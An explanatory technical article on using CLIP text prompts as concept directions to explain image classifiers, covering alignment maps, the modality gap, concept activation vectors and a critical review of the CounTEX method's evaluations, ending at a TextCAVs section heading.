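# Concept directions from text prompts in CLIP, and their use in testing which concepts drive a model's predictions

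## CLIP, concept vectors and how one model is read through another

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space. Because a photograph of a zebra and the words "a striped animal" both become vectors in that space, researchers can use the vector for "striped" as a direction and measure how far the image's vector points along it. They use such directions to examine which concepts other image classifiers detect and which ones their predictions depend on, without having to label images first. But the direction comes from CLIP rather than from the classifier being examined, and it may represent something other than what a person means by the phrase.

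### How CLIP compares an image with a text

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in one common version). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

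The measure of agreement between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A training batch of N pairs gives N×N possible combinations, of which N are real. Training raises the cosine of the real pairs and lowers it for the other N²−N. With image embeddings x and text embeddings y scaled to length one, the loss is

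$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right text for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each text. The temperature τ, which training also adjusts, sets how strongly small differences in cosine similarity affect the loss. The loss doesn't refer to specific concepts such as wheels or stripes, so if CLIP's space has a direction for stripes, it is because that direction made it easier to tell captions apart.

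The same comparison can classify images without further training, which is what "zero-shot" means here. The user writes one sentence per class, embeds the sentences, and picks the class whose sentence has the highest cosine with the image. Suppose the embeddings have only three numbers, with (2, 2, 1) for an image, (6, 3, 2) for "a photo of a truck" and (2, 6, 3) for "a photo of a deer". Their lengths are 3, 7 and 7, so the truck cosine is (12 + 6 + 2)/21 = 0.952 and the deer cosine is (4 + 12 + 3)/21 = 0.905. CLIP divides these by its trained temperature of 1/100, which gives scores of 95.2 and 90.5. The softmax (each score's exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials) then gives the truck a probability of about 99%, even though the cosines differ by less than 0.05. A concept strength is usually the cosine without this scaling, so small differences in it stay small.

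In 2021 the best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. Putting the class name into "A photo of a {label}." added 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts added another 3.5. CLIP's design is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026) describes a newer model trained with the same loss, and the best open model in its comparison reaches 85.2% on ImageNet. The paper also tested models on small details in large photographs, asking them to choose between captions that differ only in, for example, the colour of a distant statue. Every model scored within 10 points of chance on the full images, while people scored 98.6%. The image embedding may therefore contain little information that a concept direction for a small part could detect.

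### Concept vectors from labelled images

The idea of a concept as a direction is older than CLIP. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) defined the concept activation vector, or CAV. To obtain one for "striped", an analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through the network under study and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

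Kim and colleagues used the vector to measure sensitivity. Write z for the activations of an image, h_k(z) for the score of class k, and v for the CAV at length one. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S_k(z)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(z+\epsilon v)-h_k(z)}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(z)\cdot v$$

A positive value for a zebra image means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (testing with CAVs) is the share of a class's images with a positive value. It depends only on the sign of each value, not its size.

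A CAV can be fitted to any two sets of images, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each CAV many times, typically 500, against different random images, and kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless vectors, but not vectors that represent something other than the intended concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the example photographs showed suits and ties and the CAV had captured clothing rather than being in charge of a company.

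Labelling takes the most work. Some of these experiments needed only 30 images from a search engine, but each new concept needs its own set, and someone has to decide which images are fair negative examples. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues wrote in *Text2Concept* that collecting examples scales poorly with the number of concepts. An analyst who wants to test several hundred concepts on one classifier will rarely label examples for each one.

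CLIP's text encoder seemed to remove the cost, since a sentence takes its place in the space where images already lie. In the usual recipe the analyst puts the concept into a set of templates ("a photo of a {}", "a sketch of a {}"), embeds every sentence and takes the average:

$$c=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s\in T}E_{\mathrm{txt}}(s)$$

Here T is the set of sentences and E_txt is the text encoder. Other methods subtract the embedding of a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of object". The strength of the concept in an image is then the cosine between c and the image embedding. Adding a new concept takes a few passes through the text encoder. Because this approach doesn't use labeled photographs, it loses the check they provided on what a word refers to. Radford and colleagues had already found this problem with class names. "Boxer" can mean a breed of dog or an athlete, and ImageNet contains both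 the bird and the machine called "crane". Researchers have since measured subtler flaws in text directions.

### Carrying another model's embeddings into CLIP's space

A text direction applies directly to CLIP's image embeddings, but most classifiers that people want to examine have no text encoder. To connect such a classifier to CLIP, researchers split it into two parts. The encoder f turns an image x into an embedding f(x), and the head h turns that embedding into one score per class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score in h(f(x)). In many networks the head is a single linear layer. The embedding of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 numbers, and its axes do not correspond to those of CLIP's embedding.

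Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, bridged the two spaces with a linear regression. They passed the same ImageNet photographs through the classifier's encoder f and CLIP's image encoder g, and looked for the matrix M and the vector d with the smallest average squared error:

$$(M,d)=\arg\min_{M,d}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\|M f(x)+d-g(x)\right\|_2^2$$

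The fit uses no labels and no text, and about a fifth of ImageNet's training images were roughly enough for it. After it, the concept strength of an image in the classifier is the cosine between M f(x) + d and c. The restriction to a linear map plus a constant was deliberate. A more flexible function could do recognition work of its own, and the analyst would then credit the classifier with concepts that the map had supplied. Linearity also shows what the method does inside the classifier. Since

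$$(M f(x)+d)\cdot c=f(x)\cdot(M^{\top}c)+d\cdot c$$

the sentence's vector c acts on the classifier's own embedding as the direction MᵀC, with C standing for the same vector c, plus a constant that is the same for every image.

Among other checks, Moayeri and colleagues measured the map's R², the share of the variation in CLIP's embeddings that the regression predicts on images not used to fit it. Average R² for each family of ImageNet classifiers ranged from 0.60 to 0.73, so more than a quarter of the variation was unexplained even in the best family. They also measured retained accuracy, which is the accuracy of the target model's head on the mapped embeddings divided by the target model's original accuracy. For maps into CLIP, the family averages ranged from 0.68 to 0.82. Maps from CLIP into other models did worse, which they attributed to CLIP having fewer dimensions.

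They also tested whether sentences could be used to find the right images. On a task with 17 broad categories, classifiers that had never seen a class label reached 85% accuracy through the map. Most models barely beat chance at reading digits. On RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes with 28 annotated attributes, they ranked images by concept strength and compared the ranking with the annotations. The average AUROC, the probability that an image with the attribute ranks above one without it, was 0.8. Scores were highest for parts such as wheels and lowest for colours. In another of their tests, most classifiers named colours better than CLIP did, but that test used only eleven plain patches, one per colour, so RIVAL10's photographs are the better guide to how a colour direction behaves in practice.

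A poor fit undermines everything built on it. The sentences, the strengths and any rule stated in terms of them belong to CLIP's space, and the map is their only link to the classifier. If M f(x) + d lies far from g(x), a rule that holds for CLIP's embeddings need not hold for the classifier's, and a test of the rule describes CLIP and not the classifier. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, looked for this by sending embeddings into CLIP's space and back through a second fitted map, with CAVs from labelled images as the gauge. For ResNet18 the strength of "horns" went from 0.77 to 0.65 on the round trip. For VGG19, an older network whose embedding has 4,096 numbers, it fell from 0.99 to 0.44, while "wings" rose from almost zero to 0.33. (They describe the test images as having wings and no horns,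 although the scores run the other way, so the gauge or the labels may be at fault as well.)

Even when the map fits closely, a classifier can appear to detect a concept that it doesn't represent separately. Suppose a classifier's embedding carries no separate information about wheels but identifies trucks very well. Trucks in the fitting images nearly always have wheels, so the regression can predict CLIP's "wheels" component from the truck features, and the classifier appears to detect wheels. The task used to fit the map also affects the results. When Moayeri and colleagues fitted the map to classify ImageNet correctly, instead of to reproduce CLIP's embeddings, zero-shot accuracy rose by about 5 points on tasks close to ImageNet and fell by about 11 on unrelated ones. The map can also lose information. A linear map from 2,048 numbers to 512 sends at least 1,536 independent directions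 to zero, and a change along any of those can alter the classifier's prediction without changing any concept strength.

The regression is still in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it unchanged. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) fits a separate map for each component of the network, so that the mapped contributions approximately sum to CLIP's embedding. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation.

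### The modality gap and mean-centring

Inside CLIP itself, images and texts do not mix as freely as the phrase "shared space" suggests. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, found that image embeddings occupy one region and text embeddings another. They defined the modality gap as the difference between the two averages over n image-caption pairs:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

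On 5,000 pairs, the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.82, which is large for vectors of length one. Their explanation is that an untrained network already squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, two encoders with different random starting weights produce different cones, and the contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart. Later researchers have disputed the cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes: the loss itself, mismatched pairs, too little training, and captions that carry less information than their images. The gap itself is not in dispute, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes it as a common feature of models built like CLIP.

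For zero-shot classification the gap does little harm, because every class sentence sits on the same side of it. For concept strengths it is a nuisance: part of each cosine reflects the offset between the two regions and says nothing about the particular image. The common remedy is mean-centring, which *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) applied to images and concept texts alike. It subtracts each region's own average and rescales to length one:

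$$\tilde g(x)=\frac{g(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{img}}}{\|g(x)-\mu_{\mathrm{img}}\|},\qquad \tilde c=\frac{c-\mu_{\mathrm{txt}}}{\|c-\mu_{\mathrm{txt}}\|}$$

Centring can change which of two concepts comes out stronger in an image. Before rescaling, the product of the centred vectors is

$$g(x)\cdot c-\mu_{\mathrm{img}}\cdot c-g(x)\cdot\mu_{\mathrm{txt}}+\mu_{\mathrm{img}}\cdot\mu_{\mathrm{txt}}$$

Within one image, the last two terms are the same for every concept, but the second term varies. It subtracts the concept's average score over all images, so a concept that scores high on every image no longer has an advantage. A centred strength therefore measures how far a concept's score is above or below its usual level, which depends on the images used for the average. Canizales and colleagues averaged over the datasets they were studying, whereas SpLiCE's image average came from MSCOCO, a general collection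 of captioned photographs, so the same truck can have a different "wheels" strength under the two. Some differences between the regions remain after subtraction, because it aligns their centres but doesn't change their shapes.

### Presence and use

A direction can track a concept perfectly even if the model doesn't use that concept in its prediction. A concept is present in an embedding if we can read it from the embedding, and used if changing it changes the prediction. With a linear head, the score of class k is w_k·z + b_k, so a step of size ε along a direction v changes the score by ε w_k·v. If v is at right angles to w_k, the score stays the same, however clearly images sort along v. For example, a network can encode the sky behind a truck in fine detail even if the truck score doesn't depend on it.

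Cosine similarity measures whether a concept is present in an image's embedding. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) tested how well it predicts whether the classifier uses that concept. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they assembled 130 short descriptions that might be relevant to the predicted class and used Text-to-Concept to select the one most similar to the mapped embedding. They then moved the classifier's own embedding slightly in the direction that increases this similarity and recorded whether the class score rose. Across five classifiers, the score fell for 35% to 49% of the images. With descriptions drawn at random, it fell in 62% to 86% of cases, so similarity is a weak guide to which concepts a classifier uses. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, the most similar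 description was about feeding on the ground, which many birds do, while the description with the largest effect on the score was "orange mottled plumage".

Their own method chooses descriptions by that effect, and it lowered the score in at most about 4% of images. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because the method selects for the same quantity that the test measures. The whole comparison also relies on the linear map, which has the weaknesses already described.

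Different tests of whether a model uses a concept can give different answers. A derivative measures the effect of an arbitrarily small step along the concept direction. As Canizales and colleagues point out, it does not show whether the concept is necessary for the prediction or sufficient to sustain it. Deleting the concept from the embedding and running the head again tests this more directly, provided the deletion removes nothing else. Neither method checks whether the direction represents only the concept it is named after. If the vector for "wheels" also contains some road, moving along it may raise the truck score because of the road, and the analyst will report that the classifier uses wheels.

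## CounTEX: the difference between two prompts as a concept direction

The embedding of "a photo of a striped object" reflects more than stripes. Some of it stands for being a photograph and some for showing an object, and those parts match nearly any image. CounTEX, a method for explaining image classifiers, subtracts the embedding of a sentence without the concept and uses the remainder as the concept direction. It then adds and removes many such directions at once until the classifier predicts a different class. The amount of each concept that this takes is the explanation. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space*, proposed it as a replacement for concept vectors fitted to labelled images. (They are not the group around Kim and Wattenberg that introduced the CAV.)

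### Prompt subtraction in image editing

The subtraction comes from research on image editing. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses written instructions to edit images from StyleGAN, a network that generates a picture from a list of numbers. In one of its three methods, the user supplies a target such as "a sports car" and a neutral class such as "a car". The method puts both into the 80 sentence templates that CLIP's developers had used for ImageNet, averages the embeddings for each, subtracts the neutral average from the target average and scales the result to length one. It then searches for the StyleGAN internal settings that move the picture's CLIP embedding in the same direction.

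Using the difference between two prompts as a concept direction works only if text and image embeddings change in parallel. Patashnik and colleagues expected the step from "a car" to "a sports car" to point in roughly the same direction as the step from a picture of a car to a picture of a sports car, at least in regions of CLIP's space that its training covered well. Where few images lie near a prompt, an image edit based on that prompt may not match the words. They also found drastic changes hard to achieve in varied datasets, where they could easily turn tigers into lions but had much more trouble turning them into wolves.

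Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, used the text difference to retrain the generator itself. They kept a frozen copy G of the original generator, trained a second copy G′, and compared the two on the same random input u. With g for CLIP's image encoder, their loss is

$$\Delta T=E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t_{\mathrm{target}})-E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t_{\mathrm{source}}),\qquad \Delta I=g(G'(u))-g(G(u)),\qquad L=1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

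They preferred this to a single target text because pulling each picture's embedding towards the target's taught the generator to add pixel patterns that raised CLIP's score without producing the right picture. Its outputs also collapsed towards one region of the space. With a difference between two texts, every picture has to move by the same step from its own starting point, so the generator can't satisfy the loss by producing one image for all inputs. *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021) applied the same loss to a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in steps. It used pairs such as "face" and "angry face", and added an identity loss to keep the rest of the picture unchanged.

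Using the difference between two prompts to explain a classifier lacks two advantages that it has in image editing. The editing loss compares a difference between image embeddings with a difference between text embeddings, so the constant offset between image and text embeddings cancels. A concept strength compares the text difference with a single image embedding, which still contains the average image embedding. Editors can also see unwanted associations in the images they produce. When Gal and colleagues steered a face generator towards "doctor", it produced mostly men, and "nurse" had the opposite effect, because the text difference carried an association with gender as well as the profession. A concept weight such as "doctor: 0.4" doesn't show whether the direction includes such an association.

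### What the subtraction removes

Kim, Oh and colleagues used one neutral prompt for every concept, "A photo of object". The prompt with the concept depends on the concept's category, which they took from Broden, an existing library of 1,197 concepts. A colour or texture goes before "object", as in "A photo of striped object". Other concepts come after it, linked by "on" for a scene, "made of" for a material, "containing" for a part and "along with" for a second object.

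With t_c for the prompt that names concept c and t₀ for the neutral prompt, the concept direction is

$$v_c=\frac{E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t_c)-E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t_0)}{\|E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t_c)-E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t_0)\|}$$

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, with (0, 0, 1) for the neutral prompt and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for "A photo of striped object". The third number is the component that the two prompts share. Their difference is (0.6, 0, −0.2), which has length 0.63, so the normalised direction is about (0.95, 0, −0.32). The shared component has gone from 0.8 to −0.32 rather than to zero. As a result, if two images have equally strong stripes, the one that looks more like a plain "photo of object" gets the lower score for stripes.

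The example is an instance of a general rule. If both prompt embeddings have length one and their cosine is ρ, then

$$\cos(v_c,E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t_0))=-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

With ρ = 0.8 this is −0.32, as above. The leftover varies between concepts because ρ does, which affects comparisons of two concepts in the same image. It approaches zero only when the two prompts are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.98 the leftover is −0.10, but the raw difference has length 0.2, so normalising multiplies it by five, including any effect of incidental wording. CounTEX uses the plain difference, but subtracting only the part of the concept prompt that lies along the neutral one would remove the shared component. In the example, this leaves (0.6, 0, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0, 0).

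The concept direction also includes the effect of any other difference in wording between the two prompts. "A photo of object containing wheel" differs from the neutral prompt by both "wheel" and "containing", so the directions for all parts in the library include the effect of "containing", while those for colours do not. Comparing a part with a colour therefore also compares their sentence templates.

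### Changing the prediction step by step

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "polar bear" and the analyst asks what would make it "grizzly bear". CounTEX first computes the classifier's own embedding f(x) and carries it into CLIP's space with an alignment map P. There it adds a weighted sum of concept directions. A second map, Q, carries the result back, and the classifier's head h turns it into class scores:

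$$s(a)=h\Big(Q\big(P(f(x))+\textstyle\sum_i a_i v_i\big)\Big)$$

Only the weights a_i change during this procedure. Kim, Oh and colleagues fitted P and Q beforehand on ImageNet photographs, without using the labels. Both maps are small neural networks with three hidden layers. Each was first trained to predict an image's embedding in one model from its embedding in the other. The two were then trained together, with an extra penalty if mapping f(x) to CLIP's space and back did not recover f(x). A classifier that is a linear head on CLIP itself needs neither map.

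Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of three losses, with y_t for the target class and l for the number of dimensions:

$$L=\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(s(a),y_t)}_{\text{reach the target class}}+\;0.1\,\underbrace{\big(\|a\|_1+\|a\|_2\big)}_{\text{use few, small weights}}+\;0.1\,\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{l}\big\|\textstyle\sum_i a_i v_i\big\|^2}_{\text{stay near the original}}$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is small when the head assigns the target class a high probability. In the second term, ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖a‖₂ is the length of the weight vector. Kim, Oh and colleagues call the third term an identity loss and define it as the mean squared difference between the embedding before and after the change. The original embedding cancels out, which leaves the formula above. This term limits how far the embedding moves, but it does not require the new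 embedding to resemble that of any real photograph. The procedure stops when the predicted class changes, or after 100 steps.

A positive weight means that adding the concept helps to reach the target class, and a negative weight means that removing it does. In the earlier three-number example, a linear head might predict "zebra" rather than "horse" when 2z₁ − 1 is above zero, where z₁ is the embedding's first number. An image with z₁ = 0.2 gives −0.6, so the head predicts "horse". Adding the "striped" direction multiplied by a raises 2z₁ − 1 by 1.9a, so the prediction changes to "zebra" once a exceeds about 0.32. In the published explanation for the polar bear, the three concepts at the positive end were brown, campsite and monastery, and the three at the negative end were iceberg, snow and white. The colours and the ice make sense, but "monastery" is harder to account for, which suggests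 that a large weight does not always mean the classifier has learned something about the named concept.

The weights are also not unique. Broden's 1,197 directions lie in a 512-dimensional space, so many different sets of weights add up to exactly the same change in the embedding and give identical classifier outputs. Only the penalty on the weights determines whether the result is, say, some "green" with some "grass" or a larger amount of "green" alone. A weight near zero is poor evidence that the classifier does not use a concept, because a similar direction may have received the weight instead.

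CounTEX is also closer to a sensitivity measurement than the word "counterfactual" suggests. With a linear head and two classes, the first loss pushes each weight in proportion to (w_t − w_o)·v_i, where w_t and w_o are the head's vectors for the target and original classes. This product is the sensitivity of the difference between the two class scores to concept i. Only the two penalties change these proportions from step to step. With more classes or a nonlinear map, the proportions can also change between steps without the penalties. CounTEX changes many concepts together, whereas erasure sets chosen concepts to zero.

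### How unstable are vectors from labelled images?

Kim, Oh and colleagues argued for text directions partly by pointing to the weakness of their main competitor, CCE (conceptual counterfactual explanations). Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou introduced CCE in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021). Like CounTEX, CCE searches for a weighted sum of concept directions that changes the prediction, but it works in the classifier's own embedding space and takes its directions from labelled images. It needs no alignment map, but it requires example photographs for each of its 170 concepts.

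Kim, Oh and colleagues drew 30 positive and 30 negative images for "stripe" from CCE's collection, fitted a vector, and repeated this with a second random draw. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.73. They found similar disagreement across the 170 concepts, and CCE's concept rankings from the two sets of vectors correlated very weakly.

Using 30 images per set exaggerates the instability, since Abid and colleagues used 100 by default. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that when the concept images are held fixed, the variance of the fitted vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison images. Experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-text models were consistent with this. If each vector is a common direction plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.73 implies a noise variance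 of about 0.37 times the squared length of the common part. If the noise from the concept images shrinks at the same rate, using 100 images per set would cut that to about 0.11 and raise the cosine to about 0.90. This rough extrapolation suggests that much of the disagreement came from small samples.

Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as more images are added, because the score depends on the sign of each image's sensitivity, and some sensitivities are so near zero that a tiny change in the vector flips their sign. For the score, they recommend averaging many runs with modest samples. They recommend computing the vector itself from one large sample with the simplest estimator, the difference between the average concept embedding and the average random embedding.

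Larger samples also don't remove errors that every sample shares. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that the choice of labelled dataset strongly affected the explanations. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that vectors for one concept can be inconsistent across layers of the same network, mix in associated concepts, and depend on where the concept appears in the picture.

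A text direction has no sampling noise, because the same prompt always gives the same vector. But the vector depends on CLIP's training data, which an analyst cannot resample to see how much the vector would change. Any associations "stripe" acquired from the captions of 400 million pictures will be in the vector every time. This repeatability could therefore hide the kind of error that resampling reveals in a CAV.

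Kim, Oh and colleagues also argued that image-based vectors mix up concepts, because pictures chosen for "green" often show grass, and pictures of grass are nearly always green. In their example, the two methods explained how to change the prediction for a photograph of a green apple from Granny Smith to strawberry. CCE gave "grass" a large negative weight although the photograph contained no grass, while CounTEX gave "green" the most important role. They attributed the difference to the size of CLIP's training set. A single example can't establish that, and green things don't necessarily appear with grass less often in a larger collection of captioned pictures. Abid and colleagues had also tested CCE on a picture of a Granny Smith, with a better result. As they turned the picture grey, CCE's score for "greenness" rose, meaning that more green would restore the prediction.

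### Scores against the attributes of the classes

For a larger comparison, Kim, Oh and colleagues checked explanations against two datasets that list the attributes of each class: AwA2, with 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, and CUB, with 200 kinds of bird and 312 attributes. For a change from zebra to polar bear, they marked each attribute that only the polar bear has with 1 and each that only the zebra has with −1, and discarded the rest. A good explanation should give the attributes marked 1 higher weights than those marked −1. AUROC measures how often it does, and guessing scores 0.5.

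| Classifier | Dataset | CCE | CounTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a linear head | AwA2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| CLIP with a linear head | CUB | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | AwA2 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | CUB | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| ResNet50 | AwA2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| ResNet50 | CUB | 0.68 | 0.73 |

CounTEX scored higher than CCE in all six comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.17. Some of that margin may come from the images used to fit CCE's concept vectors. CCE's own concept library doesn't cover the attributes of these datasets, so Kim, Oh and colleagues collected new examples through Google image search. A search may not reliably return clean positive and negative examples of something like the colour of a bird's back, and CCE might have scored higher with carefully chosen images.

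A more serious problem is that the answer key describes animals and birds rather than the classifier. If a network told polar bears from grizzlies by a photographer's watermark, a faithful explanation would give little weight to white, brown or any other listed attribute, and it would score about 0.5. An analyst who ignored the network and ranked attributes by how much more strongly CLIP associates each word with "polar bear" than with "grizzly bear" could score very well. Kim, Oh and colleagues compared CounTEX only with CCE, so the table doesn't show how much of the 0.81 comes from the classifier and how much from CLIP's associations between attributes and animals.

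The accuracy of the classifiers makes the key even harder to defend. According to the appendix to *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation* (2023), ResNet18 identified 63% of the birds correctly and ResNet50 74%. ResNet18 got more than a third of the birds wrong, so it has presumably not learned all the attributes that separate them. Yet CounTEX scored higher on ResNet18 than on ResNet50. This is awkward if AUROC is supposed to show how well an explanation matches what the network's predictions are based on, though it need not be a fault in the method.

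Abid and colleagues had a better ground truth for testing CCE, because they built the flaw into the classifier themselves. They trained 20 models on five kinds of animal, and in each model's training data one class appeared only with a particular accompaniment, for example dogs only in snow. They then tested the model on pictures of that class without the accompaniment, and checked whether CCE listed the missing accompaniment among the top three concepts for the resulting mistakes. It did so in 95% of cases, against 4% for a model trained without the planted link and 2% for three concepts picked at random. The control model is the most important comparison because it was tested on the same pictures, so the difference has to come from what each model had learned. This is evidence that the model used the concept, not merely that it was present, although the planted links were unusually strong.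 The published comparison of CounTEX with CCE contains no test of this kind.

### Wording, map error and one edited photograph

To check whether the wording of the prompts mattered, Kim, Oh and colleagues wrote three sets of templates with the same meaning, with changes such as "having" for "containing". The concept rankings from the different sets correlated almost perfectly, while CCE's rankings from different image samples did not. The rankings are therefore consistent across wordings, but they could still reflect CLIP's biases. If CLIP links "doctor" with men, it will do so whether the prompt says "a photo of" or "a photo with". The comparison with CCE is also uneven, because swapping near-synonyms is a smaller change than drawing 30 new photographs. Switching to a CLIP model trained on other captions would have been closer to drawing a new sample.

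The alignment maps also introduce error. Kim, Oh and colleagues measured it as the squared distance between the mapped and true embeddings, divided by the true embedding's squared length. The error was 0.25 for ResNet18 and 0.22 for ResNet50 when mapping into CLIP's space, and 0.33 and 0.23 when mapping back. For comparison, the distance between different images of the same class was 0.68 to 0.77 on the same scale. Training the maps on 50 images per class instead of all of ImageNet raised the errors moderately, to between 0.26 and 0.35.

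Beating that benchmark shows that the mapped embedding is closer to that of its own image than to that of a typical image in the same class. The fit is still loose, since a squared error of 0.25 means that the mapped vector misses the true one by about half the true vector's length. The maps don't return the exact starting embedding, so the head may give different scores even when every weight is zero. The share of images whose predicted class changes from the round trip alone would have been useful alongside the AUROC scores, which are lower for both ResNets than for the classifier that needs no map.

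The hippopotamus experiment comes closest to testing what a classifier uses. A linear head on CLIP, trained on AwA2, had mistaken a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. CounTEX gave "water" the largest positive weight and "field" the largest negative one. Kim, Oh and colleagues then used a text-guided image editor to replace the background with water while keeping the animal, and the classifier changed its prediction to hippopotamus. It could plausibly have learned to rely on the background because rhinoceroses consistently stood in fields in the training pictures, while hippopotamuses were frequently in water.

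This test edited the photograph rather than an embedding, so it avoids the problem that an altered embedding may match no possible image. But it used only one photograph and had no control edit, such as a street or a snowfield behind the same animal. Without a control, it's unclear whether the water mattered or whether any background other than a field would have had the same effect. The editor also generates its pictures from CLIP embeddings, so the direction, the edit and the classifier all relied on the same kind of model. An editor built without CLIP would have given a more independent check.

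### A reimplementation on private photographs

*Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) adapts CounTEX's weighted sum of directions to classifiers of chest X-rays. Baia and Cavallaro (2025) made a more thorough comparison in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, using classifiers that label photographs as private or public. CounTEX's code is not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description. They used a learning rate of 10⁻² instead of the 10⁻¹⁰ printed in the original paper, which would hardly change the weights in 100 steps. Their classifier was a linear head on OmniBind, another model that places images and texts in one space, so they did not need an alignment map, which could have distorted the results.

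Baia and Cavallaro's version of CounTEX changed the prediction for every image in two datasets, PrivacyAlert and VISPR. It often needed more than 50 concepts to do so, while Ramaswamy and colleagues found in their studies that people can make use of at most 32. Baia and Cavallaro then used an image tagger to look in each photograph for the three concepts with the largest negative weights, which are those CounTEX would remove to change the prediction from private to public. The tagger found 35% of these concepts in PrivacyAlert and 15% in VISPR. Many images also received nearly identical explanations.

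An explanation that removes a concept the image doesn't contain is hard to interpret. In CCE, Abid and colleagues prevent this by limiting each weight so that the search can't remove a concept that is already absent from the image, add one that is already present, or add more of a concept than any training image contains. CounTEX has no such limits, and its penalty on the size of the weights doesn't replace them. An analyst could add limits, but would first need a threshold for when a text direction counts as present in an image. CCE gets its threshold from the classifier it fits to labelled examples.

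Baia and Cavallaro were comparing CounTEX with their own method, DeX, and the results differ partly because the two methods get their concepts from different sources. DeX draws its concepts from a language model's description of the photograph, which helps explain why the tagger found about 76% of them. CounTEX had to choose from a fixed list that Baia and Cavallaro had assembled from a privacy taxonomy and their own additions. They also didn't check the scores on AwA2 and CUB, where the lists of attributes fit the images much better. Their results do show that CounTEX can change every prediction and still name mostly irrelevant concepts.

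DeX and CounTEX build directions by the same prompt subtraction, but they differ in which concepts they offer and how many they change at once. DeX subtracts one full-length direction, for a phrase that combines up to three concepts, and checks whether the class changes. Its edited embeddings had an average cosine of 0.64 with the originals, a turn of about 50 degrees, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for CounTEX. A classifier may change its prediction after a move this large in almost any direction. Baia and Cavallaro tested this by trying 200 random noise vectors per image. At least one vector changed the prediction with a confidence of 0.5 or more for 22% of images in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR. At a confidence of 0.7, the shares were 3% and 26%. So in VISPR, even a confident change of class is weak evidence that the classifier depended on the removed concept.

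## TextCAVs: measuring a classifier's sensitivity to a described concept

Baia and Cavallaro's tests with noise vectors showed that a large step can change a prediction even in a random direction. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) avoids this problem by using a derivative. This method for debugging image classifiers turns a written description into a direction in the classifier's own embedding space and computes how fast a class score rises along it. It keeps TCAV's sensitivity measure but replaces the labelled photographs with text, so users can test a new idea about a model as soon as they can put it into words.

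### Carrying a sentence into the classifier's space

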